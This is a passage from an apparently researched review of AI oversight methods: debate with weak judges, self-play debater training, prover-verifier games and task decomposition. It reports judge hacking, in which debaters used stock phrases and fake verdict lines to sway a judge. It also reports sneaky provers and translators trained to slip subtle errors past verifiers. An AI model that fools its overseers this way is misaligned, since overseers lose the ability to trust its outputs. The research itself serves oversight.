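It is also unclear how much the judge assessed solutions independently of the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but the researchers conclude that the judge is likely "just rubber stamping". The high rates of checking in the table seem to conflict with this conclusion, but they cover only correct verdicts, and a judge can work through a solution and still be led to the critic's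 answer.

If the judge mostly copies the critic, the method works only when the critic is honest. These critics had no reason to mislead anyone, because they could choose their position and nobody rewarded them for winning. A commenter on the post called the setup "a scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research needs to test opponents who are trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version is not adversarial and hope to train models in both adversarial and non-adversarial games.

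The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, because judges score higher on it when their verdicts are more evenly split. The researchers replied with plain accuracy figures. Accuracy was about 11 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy in both puzzle pairings, and 7.6 points higher for the larger Qwen pair on code, so the choice of macro-F1 does not explain debate's advantage.

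On a later set of mathematics problems, debate beat consultancy by 2.5 points of accuracy for the larger Qwen pair and 5 points for gpt-oss. This comparison makes debate look more useful than it was, because the gpt-oss judge did about as well when it saw only the proposed solution (a macro-F1 of 0.750) as it did after a debate (0.746). After consultancy it scored 0.682. The proposer's speeches made the judge too willing to agree, and the critic roughly offset this.

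### People as judges

Debate is meant to help people, who may use arguments differently from a small language model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and weaker models as judges, without a hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Judges chose a claim before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged the groups of people so that about half of each group started with a false belief about the general topic.

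People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started 10 points behind the consultancy group and finished 9 points ahead, so some of its gain may have come from a starting accuracy that was low by chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also modest for a choice between two claims.

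Model judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no beliefs to start from, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debates to 90.4% after them (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly. These models already knew most of the answers, so they may have differed from people partly because they had less to learn. That does not explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the score expected from guessing.

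## Debaters trained by self-play (Anthropic 2023 and New York University 2024)

The experiments described so far used existing models told to argue, although debate is meant to be a training method. Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate in 2023 and found that better debaters did not make the judge noticeably more accurate. In 2024 a team at New York University trained a small open model to debate and got a small improvement in the judge's accuracy.

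### Anthropic's first attempt

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The debates used 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. Anthropic had previously tried debates with several rounds, but the models lost coherence and failed to engage with each other's points.

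The debaters and the judge all started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. In self-play, one model writes the arguments for both answers. The judge then produces a raw score, or logit, for each answer, and the difference between the two logits is the reward:

- Reward for the argument for A = logit(A) − logit(B)
- Reward for the argument for B = logit(B) − logit(A)

This difference is the natural logarithm of the judge's odds. If the judge gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%, the argument for A gets a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, and the argument for B gets −2.2. Reinforcement learning then trains the debater to produce more arguments like the first and fewer like the second. The team also added a reward from a preference model, which scores the general quality of a text, but later found that the debaters learned much the same without it.

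The debaters' reward does not depend on which answer is right, but while the debaters trained, the team also trained the judge to predict the right answer from the two arguments. The team also trained a "blind" judge that saw only the questions and answers.

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

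Each figure for the judge that reads the arguments is an average over all the debaters, so the 4.6-point rise comes from training the judge. The debaters also became more persuasive with training, as measured by their Elo ratings, and best-of-N sampling raised those ratings further. But in debates between equally strong opponents, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' rating and the judge's accuracy. Training may have helped the side with the wrong answer about as much as the side with the right one. Radhakrishnan suspects that the models of the time were not capable enough for the relationship to appear, and does not consider the result strong evidence against debate.

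The first experiments also produced a mild case of judge hacking. Before the team began training the judge, the debater learned to open its arguments for wrong answers with a stock remark that the other answer might appear correct at first glance, but a closer look favored this one. The judge tended to favor arguments that used this remark. The problem went away once the team trained the judge alongside the debaters, presumably because a judge trained on the right answers can learn that the remark tends to accompany wrong ones. Like the fine-tuning by George and colleagues, this remedy needs questions with known answers.

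The program that checked quotations also caused problems. In one sample debate, the question was where a character called Dan took another called Blote, and the right answer was a prison. The debater defending that answer quoted a passage about a machine passing "through a barred door", but the program marked the quotation as unverified, and the judge had been told to trust only verified ones. The opponent had several verified quotations about a time machine factory.

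### A judge that does not simply agree

Arnesen and colleagues at New York University also hid QuALITY stories from the judge. They first repaired the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which agreed with untrained consultants 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants' claims were right. Its stated probabilities were also overconfident, which mattered because the team wanted to use them as rewards.

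The team fine-tuned the judge to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence, using 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. About 10% of the human verdicts may be wrong, so this judge learned from imperfect supervision, whereas Anthropic's judge learned from the right answers.

A preliminary post by the same team, *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), gives results for an earlier version of the judge. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 69% to 74% and lowered its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, from 0.29 to 0.17. A judge that always answers 50% would score 0.25. The team also tested two tricks for a debater with the wrong answer: restating the question and that answer at the start and end of its speech, and finishing with a line that looked like the judge's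 own verdict. Both tricks had raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points before fine-tuning, and neither worked afterward. The researchers tested only tricks they had thought of, and a debater in training may find others.

### Turning debates into training pairs

The debaters were copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct with a context window long enough for a whole story. They were much less capable than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, so their only advantage was having the story.

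The team first trained the model to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 by human debaters and 2,010 by GPT-4-Turbo debaters. According to the preliminary post, open models needed this step because those the team tried without it often ran out of space before reaching their main argument. They also imitated school debaters, even opening with "Good morning, judge".

Self-play came next. A debate had two turns, and both sides spoke at the same time in each. To find out which speeches worked, the researchers let one side, the target, try alternatives:

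1. The target writes two opening speeches and its opponent writes one. This gives two versions of the first turn.
2. In each version, the target writes two alternative second speeches. There are now four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence in the target's answer.

Each round gave three pairs of speeches to compare. The two openings made one pair, and the second speeches made two more, one for each opening. The team ran two rounds on each of 1,252 questions, so that each side was the target once, which gave 3 × 2 × 1,252 = 7,512 pairs.

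The score of a second speech is the judge's confidence at the end of the debate. Each opening leads to two debates, so its score is the average of the two final confidence levels. For example, if the judge's confidence is 0.9 and 0.7 in the debates that follow the first opening, and 0.6 and 0.4 in those that follow the second, the openings score 0.8 and 0.5.

The team did this twice. The second time, the newly trained model produced another 7,512 pairs, and the team went back to the imitation model and trained it on all 15,024.

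### The training objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the better output more likely relative to the worse one. The ordinary version uses only the fact that one output is better. Arnesen and colleagues changed it to take account of how much better the judge found it. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = H(P, P_θ) + α·π_θ(y_w)

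where

P = σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁))

P_θ = σ(β·[log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, which contains the question, the story and the debate so far, and y₀ and y₁ are two speeches for the same side.
- r(y) is the score of a speech, as worked out above.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.
- γ sets how much a difference in score counts. It was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy.
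- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a fixed reference model.
- β, which was 0.5, limits how far the model drifts from the reference.
- P is the target preference for y₀ over y₁, and P_θ is the preference that the model's probabilities imply.
- H is the cross-entropy between them, which is smallest when P_θ equals P.
- y_w is the speech with the higher score, and α, which was 0.005, is the weight of a small extra term meant to make that speech more likely.

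Taken literally, the plus sign before the extra term would make the better speech less likely, so the formula presumably means a penalty that shrinks as that speech's probability grows.

For the two second speeches that scored 0.9 and 0.7, the target P is σ(7 × 0.2), or about 0.80. Ignoring the small term, the model reaches this target when its odds of producing the better speech rather than the worse one are e^(1.4/0.5), or about 16, times the reference model's. If the scores were 0.71 and 0.70, the target would be 0.52 and the model would hardly change. Ordinary DPO would set the target at 1 in both cases, treating a negligible difference like a large one.

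The team also tried rewards based on the logarithm of the judge's confidence or on its log-odds. After one round of training, debaters trained with these rewards beat those trained with ordinary DPO in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively, and debaters rewarded on plain confidence narrowly beat both.

### Judge accuracy after training

The researchers used 433 questions to test versions of the model from different stages of training. Based on tournament ratings, the model's expected win rate against the other versions rose from 31% before self-play training to 67% after it. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the final model debated a copy of itself than when the starting model did (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and training had not rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate.

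Consultants were trained in the same way, with the sole goal of persuading the judge. The judge accepted 36% of their claims at the start of training and about 50% at the end, but its accuracy showed no trend. Khan and colleagues had seen accuracy fall as consultants became more persuasive. The preliminary post attributes the difference to the fine-tuned judge, which no longer favored whoever was talking. This supports the objection that the earlier fall was largely due to the judge.

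Differences in the use of evidence may explain why debater training helped at New York University but not at Anthropic. The final debaters at New York University quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting model did, while the amount of quotation in Anthropic's experiments stayed roughly constant. A judge that cannot read the story learns about it mainly from quotations. Starting with an 8-billion-parameter model may also have helped, because a model that small is a poor debater at first and has more basic skills to gain. The number of turns probably does not explain the difference, because Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters for a single turn and again found that accuracy rose with skill.

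### What an opponent adds

In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and can compare the two side by side. The debaters can also answer each other, and they have trained against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues introduced two new versions of consultancy to separate the effects of these differences. Both use the consultants described above and change only how the judge reads their speeches.

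| Format | What the judge does | Accuracy over all stages of training |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Reads the case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Reads the case for each answer separately; the researchers average the two results | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads both cases together, by consultants who never see each other's speeches | 75% |
| Debate | Reads both cases together, by debaters who see each other's openings before their second speech | 77% |

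Most of the 9-point gap between single consultancy and debate comes from the judge hearing both sides. Ensembling adds 4 points, which suggests that one answer often has better evidence behind it. Showing the judge both cases side by side adds 3 more, and the remaining 2 come from features specific to debate.

Those 2 points come mainly from the harder questions. Before its self-play training, the debater chose the correct answer to 66% of the questions. On these easier questions, the judge was right in 82.5% of debates and 82.2% of double consultancies. On the questions the debater got wrong, the figures were 65.7% and 62.0%. The judge's accuracy also rose with debater skill in both groups. This is mildly encouraging, since developers would want debate for hard questions, but the researchers do not report whether the trained debaters got better at choosing the right answer.

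Training also reduced the number of words the consultants quoted by 70%, although the figures varied so much that this trend is barely significant. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from its first speech.

To test whether these habits would persuade a different judge, the researchers gave the speeches to GPT-4o without fine-tuning it for judging. Debaters who won more often with the original judge also won more often with GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that consultants were learning what worked on one particular judge, while debaters were learning to argue better in general. Part of the difference may arise because the consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation, and because a judge without fine-tuning may agree with consultants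 whatever they say.

### Refutation made no visible difference

Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that refutation influenced their judge, although the case for debate depends on it. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could reply to the other, as after two-turn debates. Its accuracy with double consultancy, which also has no replies, was within 2 points of its accuracy with debate.

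One published transcript suggests a reason. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling to colonize planets as missionaries or to make money. Each begins its rebuttal by calling the other's argument "a misinterpretation" of a character's words. The judge cannot read the story, so it has little basis for deciding who is misreading it. The researchers leave open whether the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge failed to use the refutations.

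The one-turn experiments suggest that training against an opponent helps even when the models cannot reply to each other. With one turn, a debate and a double consultancy look the same to the judge, and only the models' training differs. In the second half of training, every debate model led to higher judge accuracy than every consultancy model, and the difference was significant except against the final consultant. This may be because unsupported claims and repetition work badly when the judge can compare them with an opponent's evidence, so debaters do not learn to rely on them.

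This benefit is less certain than the finding about hearing both sides. In the team's preliminary experiments with one-turn debates, double consultancy was about as accurate as debate (p = 0.38), and accuracy rose with skill almost identically in both. Those experiments used other open models and varied skill mainly through best-of-N sampling and different starting models, so they tested the effect of training less directly.

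The lack of an effect from refutation may be specific to this setting. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from later speeches, but their critic's first message, which did help, was itself a reply to a solution that the judge could see. The type of judge may also matter. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate corrected people's beliefs more reliably than it corrected those of weaker models, though the comparison did not isolate the effect of rebuttals. For debates about hidden stories with a model as judge, Arnesen and colleagues seem right that the judge benefits from a second source of evidence and that the exchange between the debaters has not yet been shown to help.

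### Training a weak supervisor on debates

Debates can also serve as study material for a supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combined debate with weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one in the hope that it will outperform its teacher. The debaters had no training in debate. The method has three steps:

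1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, debate whether a proposed answer is correct. The first argues that it is, the second argues that it is not and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
2. Four copies of the weak model, Qwen-7B, learn to label answers as correct or incorrect. They train on questions with known answers, and each reads a different sampled debate about every question.
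3. The four weak models label new questions, and Qwen-14B trains on the average of their labels.

Lang and colleagues measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered: (accuracy of the strong model trained on weak labels − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model). The weak model in this formula is trained without debates. The test sets are BoolQ, SciQ (science questions), CosmosQA (common-sense reading) and AnthropicHH (people's preferences between chatbot replies).

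| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model without debates | 90.0% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| Strong model, labels from that weak model | 91.5% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 49.5% |
| Strong model, labels from one weak model with debates | 91.7% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Strong model, labels from four weak models with debates | 92.6% | 88.7% | 88.8% | 50.2% |
| Strong model, correct labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% | 50.8% |
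| Share of the gap recovered by the full method | 76.5% | 69.2% | 56.5% | 70.0% |

The recovered shares are percentages of small possible gains. On SciQ, 76.5% means 2.6 points out of a possible 3.4, and the strong model recovered 1.5 of those points without any debates. The AnthropicHH result means very little because all the scores, even those with correct labels, are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

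Debates helped a single weak model by at most 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from using four weak models that had read different debates. Four weak models that shared the same debates did barely better than one, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. Lang and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the variety of arguments, and that one small model may be unable to make full use of a long transcript. Replacing the debates with consultancies gave roughly the same results as using no arguments, but the consultant spoke for only one turn.

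More than three turns of debate lowered accuracy, because Qwen-14B handled long transcripts poorly. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation. Every question needs two debaters and several turns, and the best version repeats this for four weak models. The strong model was only twice the size of the weak one, so the experiment does not show whether the gains would hold with a wider gap between supervisor and student.

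## Provers trained to be checkable by a smaller model (OpenAI, 2024)

Debate gives a weak judge two arguments to compare. Another approach trains a model to write a single solution that a weaker model can check without an opponent's help. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier learned to tell which were correct. People could still check the prover's solutions quickly after this training, but the prover solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the answers right.

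### Completeness and soundness

The researchers call reasoning "legible" if a reader can easily check it. A legible solution lets the reader verify the answer, even if the model found it in some other way.

The paper defines checkability with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier checks the claims of a powerful prover that may be lying. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to a problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, where 1 means accept and 0 means reject.

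- Completeness: for every x, π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every prover π′ from the same model family, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

A verifier that accepts everything fails soundness, and one that rejects everything fails completeness. Neural networks will not meet either standard perfectly, so the team looked for approximate versions of both. The prover should usually be right, the verifier should accept most of the prover's correct solutions, and a prover trained for a limited time to fool the verifier should rarely succeed.

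Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the players reach an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers then respond as well as they can. The proof assumes a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but language models are more limited. Training also may not find the equilibrium.

### A round of training

Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation spent on a model's initial training. The team extended the GSM8K word problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and split the set in half, so that the two models never trained on the same problems. A round then went as follows:

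1. The team collects solutions from the untrained prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds. Half of each prover's solutions are right.
2. It trains the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong solutions to the same problem.
3. It prompts the prover to play one of two roles, chosen at random. The helpful prover should solve the problem. The sneaky prover should introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
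4. Reinforcement learning rewards the prover for solutions that suit its role and convince the verifier.
5. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

Both models start each round from their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changes, so the next verifier learns from examples of any trick that worked in the previous round.

The reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the solutions the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for an answer that suits the role and −V′ for one that does not. The table applies this rule to four invented solutions.

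| Solution | Verifier's score | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses more reward for the third solution, which is correct but unconvincing, than for the second, which is wrong but fairly convincing. This departs from the theory, which requires any answer that fits the prover's role to earn more than any answer that does not.

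The team departed from the theory for a practical reason. With a reward that followed the theory more closely, the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that a verifier then learns to recognize the sneaky prover's style without learning to find mistakes. With the reward in the table, the classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last round.

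Every stage of this training uses the correct answers. The verifier learns from them, and a program compares the prover's final answers with them to set the reward, whereas the reward for debaters trained by self-play depends only on the judge's verdict. Because they relied on known answers, Kirchner and colleagues did not test supervision of work that nobody can check. They suggest, but did not test, that a prover trained on problems with known answers might stay legible on other problems.

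### Training for correctness alone

As a baseline, the team rewarded the prover only for correct final answers. The prover became much more accurate, but its solutions became harder to read. It started solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They could reliably judge solutions the prover wrote before this training, but they were slower and less accurate with solutions it wrote afterward. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the later solutions. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

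### The legibility tax

The helpful prover's accuracy improved over the rounds but stayed below that of the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. According to OpenAI's summary, the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as the correctness-only model, which, combined with those figures, implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

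| Prover | Correct answers | People checking its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | About 40% (implied) | Reliable |
| Trained only for correctness | 80% | Slower, with nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover after the last round | 60% | About as reliable as before training |

Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy, about 20 percentage points here, a legibility tax. It is one of several drawbacks of training models for oversight.

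People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds, but they ended up only about as accurate as they had been with the untrained prover. The training therefore kept solutions about as legible as they were at the start while the prover became more accurate.

This is fairly good evidence, because the main human study was large and carefully designed. The team collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors and excluded four who did no better than chance. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and worked for at most four hours, to limit practice and fatigue. The study left out problems on which a prover's 128 attempts were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round, so its results apply mainly to problems of medium difficulty for the model.

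The size of the tax is less certain. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, and they know of no principled way to choose when to stop. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell near the end of each round, possibly because the same network was learning to give wrong answers in its sneaky role. Using two separate networks might have reduced the tax. The team tested only one set of fairly easy problems with standardized solutions, so the tax could be quite different for research mathematics or software.

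### Sneaky solutions and a flawed pilot

The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to spot. In one early solution, it had to find how long a student spent on the third of three exams. It added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33.

A solution from a later round concerned two roommates who share the cost of paint. It correctly added the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, then divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers. The result should be 2.875, which rounds up to three gallons, but the solution gave 3.25 and rounded up to four. The remaining steps followed correctly from this error, so each roommate paid $100 instead of $75. GPT-4's ratings of short passages showed the same pattern. The average passage in a wrong solution became more valid over the rounds, while the worst passage still scored very low.

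The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new provers to play only the sneaky role, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that three attacks are far from a complete test.

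The paper's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging sneaky solutions as training went on. This would suggest that small models and people miss similar mistakes, so a small model can substitute for a human checker. But the result comes from a pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the training rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden a larger one. The evidence about helpful solutions comes from the main study and is much stronger. The sneaky prover is also interesting as a stand-in for a dishonest model, although here the developers asked it to deceive.

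### How small the verifier can be

The method worked only when the verifier was neither too weak nor too strong.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and a weak prover with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Stable training |
| Equal | An accurate prover with poor legibility, and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's solutions could turn into nonsense. One prover was asked for the age of a girl's father, which was 45. It wrote repeatedly that it would define "useful concepts" and "useful notations", and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that checking may be impossible for a verifier below some level of ability. They think the sneaky prover could too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. They cannot rule out that better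 training settings would have fixed both cases. Their human data on the equal-sized verifier also come from the flawed pilot.

If there really is a lower limit, it matters for supervising very capable models. Developers could use larger verifiers as provers improve, but people might not be able to follow the solutions that satisfy them. The experiments show that legibility carried over from one small model to people on problems that people find easy, but they do not show how far that extends.

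The team also tried a simpler method, similar to RLHF, that rewarded the prover only for its score from the verifier, with no roles and no check on its answers. This led to judge hacking. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then added its solutions to the verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit. The pilot found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions, so there is no good evidence that this method makes solutions more legible.

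### A verifier that cannot ask questions

OpenAI's verifier read one solution at a time and could not reply, so in this respect the setup is closer to consultancy than to debate. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, argue that a single message limits what a verifier can check. As in the theory of debate, a verifier can check only problems in NP from one message, but can check problems in PSPACE through a longer exchange.

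One of their experiments used graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. A verifier can choose a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can find a similar point, the networks probably match. A verifier that only receives a message cannot run this test because it cannot ask the prover a question.

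In a second experiment, GPT-4o provers helped GPT-4o mini verifiers decide whether Python programs met their specifications. For each problem, Hammond and Adam-Day used one working program and one with a subtle bug. They trained both models on labeled examples. Every format did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and the largest gains, about 11%, came when the verifier could question one or two provers. But the lone verifier became much more accurate when they changed the training so that the correct label sometimes replaced its guess, so some of the original advantage may have come from a poorly trained baseline.

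### A separate translator

In OpenAI's experiment, the prover worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier read to check it. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that using one text for both lowered accuracy, and suggested letting one model reason freely while another rewrites its work for the reader. Kim and Lee tried this approach in 2026.

They first changed the definition of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover always to be right, but Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is right. A model can then be checkable even if it gets some problems wrong. The training, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game, has three parts:

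1. They train a solver only to give correct answers, and then stop changing it.
2. They train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one.
3. They train a verifier to tell solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones. They alternate between training the translator and the verifier for eight rounds.

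The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems from an expanded version of GSM8K.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This is expected, because the translator's prompt contains the answer and its reward penalizes changing it. Kim and Lee did not run a human study to test whether the translations are easier to check. They observe that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and publish a few examples. *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (2026) uses a weak student model to measure legibility, which could be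 cheaper than recruiting people.

The comparison with the ordinary game probably makes the translator look better than it should. In Kim and Lee's reproduction of that game, the prover gained only 27% as much accuracy as the trained solver, whereas OpenAI's prover gained about half as much as its correctness-only model. Kim and Lee used different models and a somewhat different training method, and stopped after the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in round 4. Their ordinary prover also could not reason before writing its solution, which they acknowledge may have been another main cause of the tax. If so, letting an ordinary prover think in a private scratchpad first might remove much of the tax without a translator.

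### Explaining an answer that is already fixed

In one published example of what can go wrong, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 126 for today, adds 42 and answers 168. Before training, the faithful translator included all of these steps. By round 8, its explanation leaves out the addition and goes straight from 126 to the answer, 168. The sneaky translator's explanation has the same steps but gives the answer as 126.

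In this case, training removed the step that readers need to tell the right answer from the wrong one. A prover that has to work out the answer in the text the verifier reads may get the answer wrong if it leaves out a step, but a translator already has the answer, so it can skip the reasoning without losing accuracy. A good verifier should reject such gaps, but this one evidently did not penalize them enough. One example cannot show how common the problem is.

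The translator also has to explain the solver's wrong answers, because a faithful translation keeps them. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. Kim and Lee note in their proof that when the solver is wrong, the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to trick the verifier.

To discourage this, the researchers make the practical reward negative when the solver is wrong, but this works imperfectly. The translator writes four versions, and the researchers rescale the verifier's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the solver is wrong, a version with an above-average score s earns −s, and one with a below-average score earns −2. With four versions, s cannot exceed about 1.7, so a version that makes the wrong answer more convincing than average always earns more than one that makes it less convincing than average. The translator therefore has little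 reason to expose the solver's errors.

Answer accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the solver is right on 57 of 100 problems, but the verifier can confirm only 40 of those answers from the translations. The system's accuracy is still 57%, but someone who uses only confirmed answers has 40 correct ones. The legibility tax would then show up as the 17 correct answers that the verifier cannot confirm. We would need to know how many right answers the verifier accepts and how many wrong ones it rejects to tell whether the translator removes the tax. Kim and Lee report average verifier scores during training, which do not provide these counts.

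Using a separate translator may still be safer. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's reasoning to please a reader could teach the model to hide its intentions. With a translator, the solver's reasoning isn't trained this way, and an overseer can inspect it if it remains readable.

For a math problem, it hardly matters who writes the proof or how the solver found the answer, as long as the proof is valid. Many other tasks have no complete proof. If a solver recommends a design for a city's transit system, a translator might write a sensible argument for it that has nothing to do with why the solver chose it. The overseer could check every claim in that argument and still miss what is wrong with the design.

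## Models that break tasks into parts: the evidence on amplification

In amplification the overseer decides what to ask, so an important omission should be less likely than when a translator chooses what its explanation covers. Researchers have tested whether language models can split tasks up and whether people can use the parts. Splitting improved answers to questions about scientific papers and helped people repair computer programs, but it failed completely at detecting deception when a model chose the parts.

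### A single turn of the loop

The training step of amplification, in which the model learns to give the combined answer by itself, is called distillation.

Christiano and colleagues (2018) ran the full process of iterated amplification, including the repeated training, but only on toy problems that a hand-written algorithm split into parts. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists iterated amplification among the oversight methods not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. The studies below test splitting tasks and recombining the answers, but not the repeated training.

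*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project that came fairly close to amplification. In 2021, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to summarize books by summarizing short sections and then summarizing the summaries. People could give feedback on the small steps. The trained model still worked through a book piece by piece, whereas amplification would go on to train a model that summarizes the book in one go.

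Without distillation, every answer needs the full set of model calls, so the method continues to use a lot of compute. Distillation also matters for honesty, because if the combined answer contains a mistake, the model learns it and then helps the overseer with the next round of questions. Experiments without distillation can't show whether such mistakes disappear or accumulate over successive rounds.

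### Debugging a decomposition by hand

Reppert and his co-authors wanted to improve Elicit, a research assistant that their organization, Ought, had built. To answer a question about a paper, Elicit used a small model to rank the paragraphs by relevance, and then used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to answer from the top one.

The researchers ran this system on papers for which they had correct answers. When it made a mistake, they looked through a record of every model call to find the step that had failed. They then split that step further or rewrote its prompt, and tried again.

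One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit got 14 of 48 trials wrong, each time because the paragraph it had picked did not contain the clearest evidence. The new version prompted the model to list the groups in the trial, describe each one and identify any that looked like a placebo group. In a second approach, it queried the model about every paragraph separately and combined the answers.

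| Task | Original system | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
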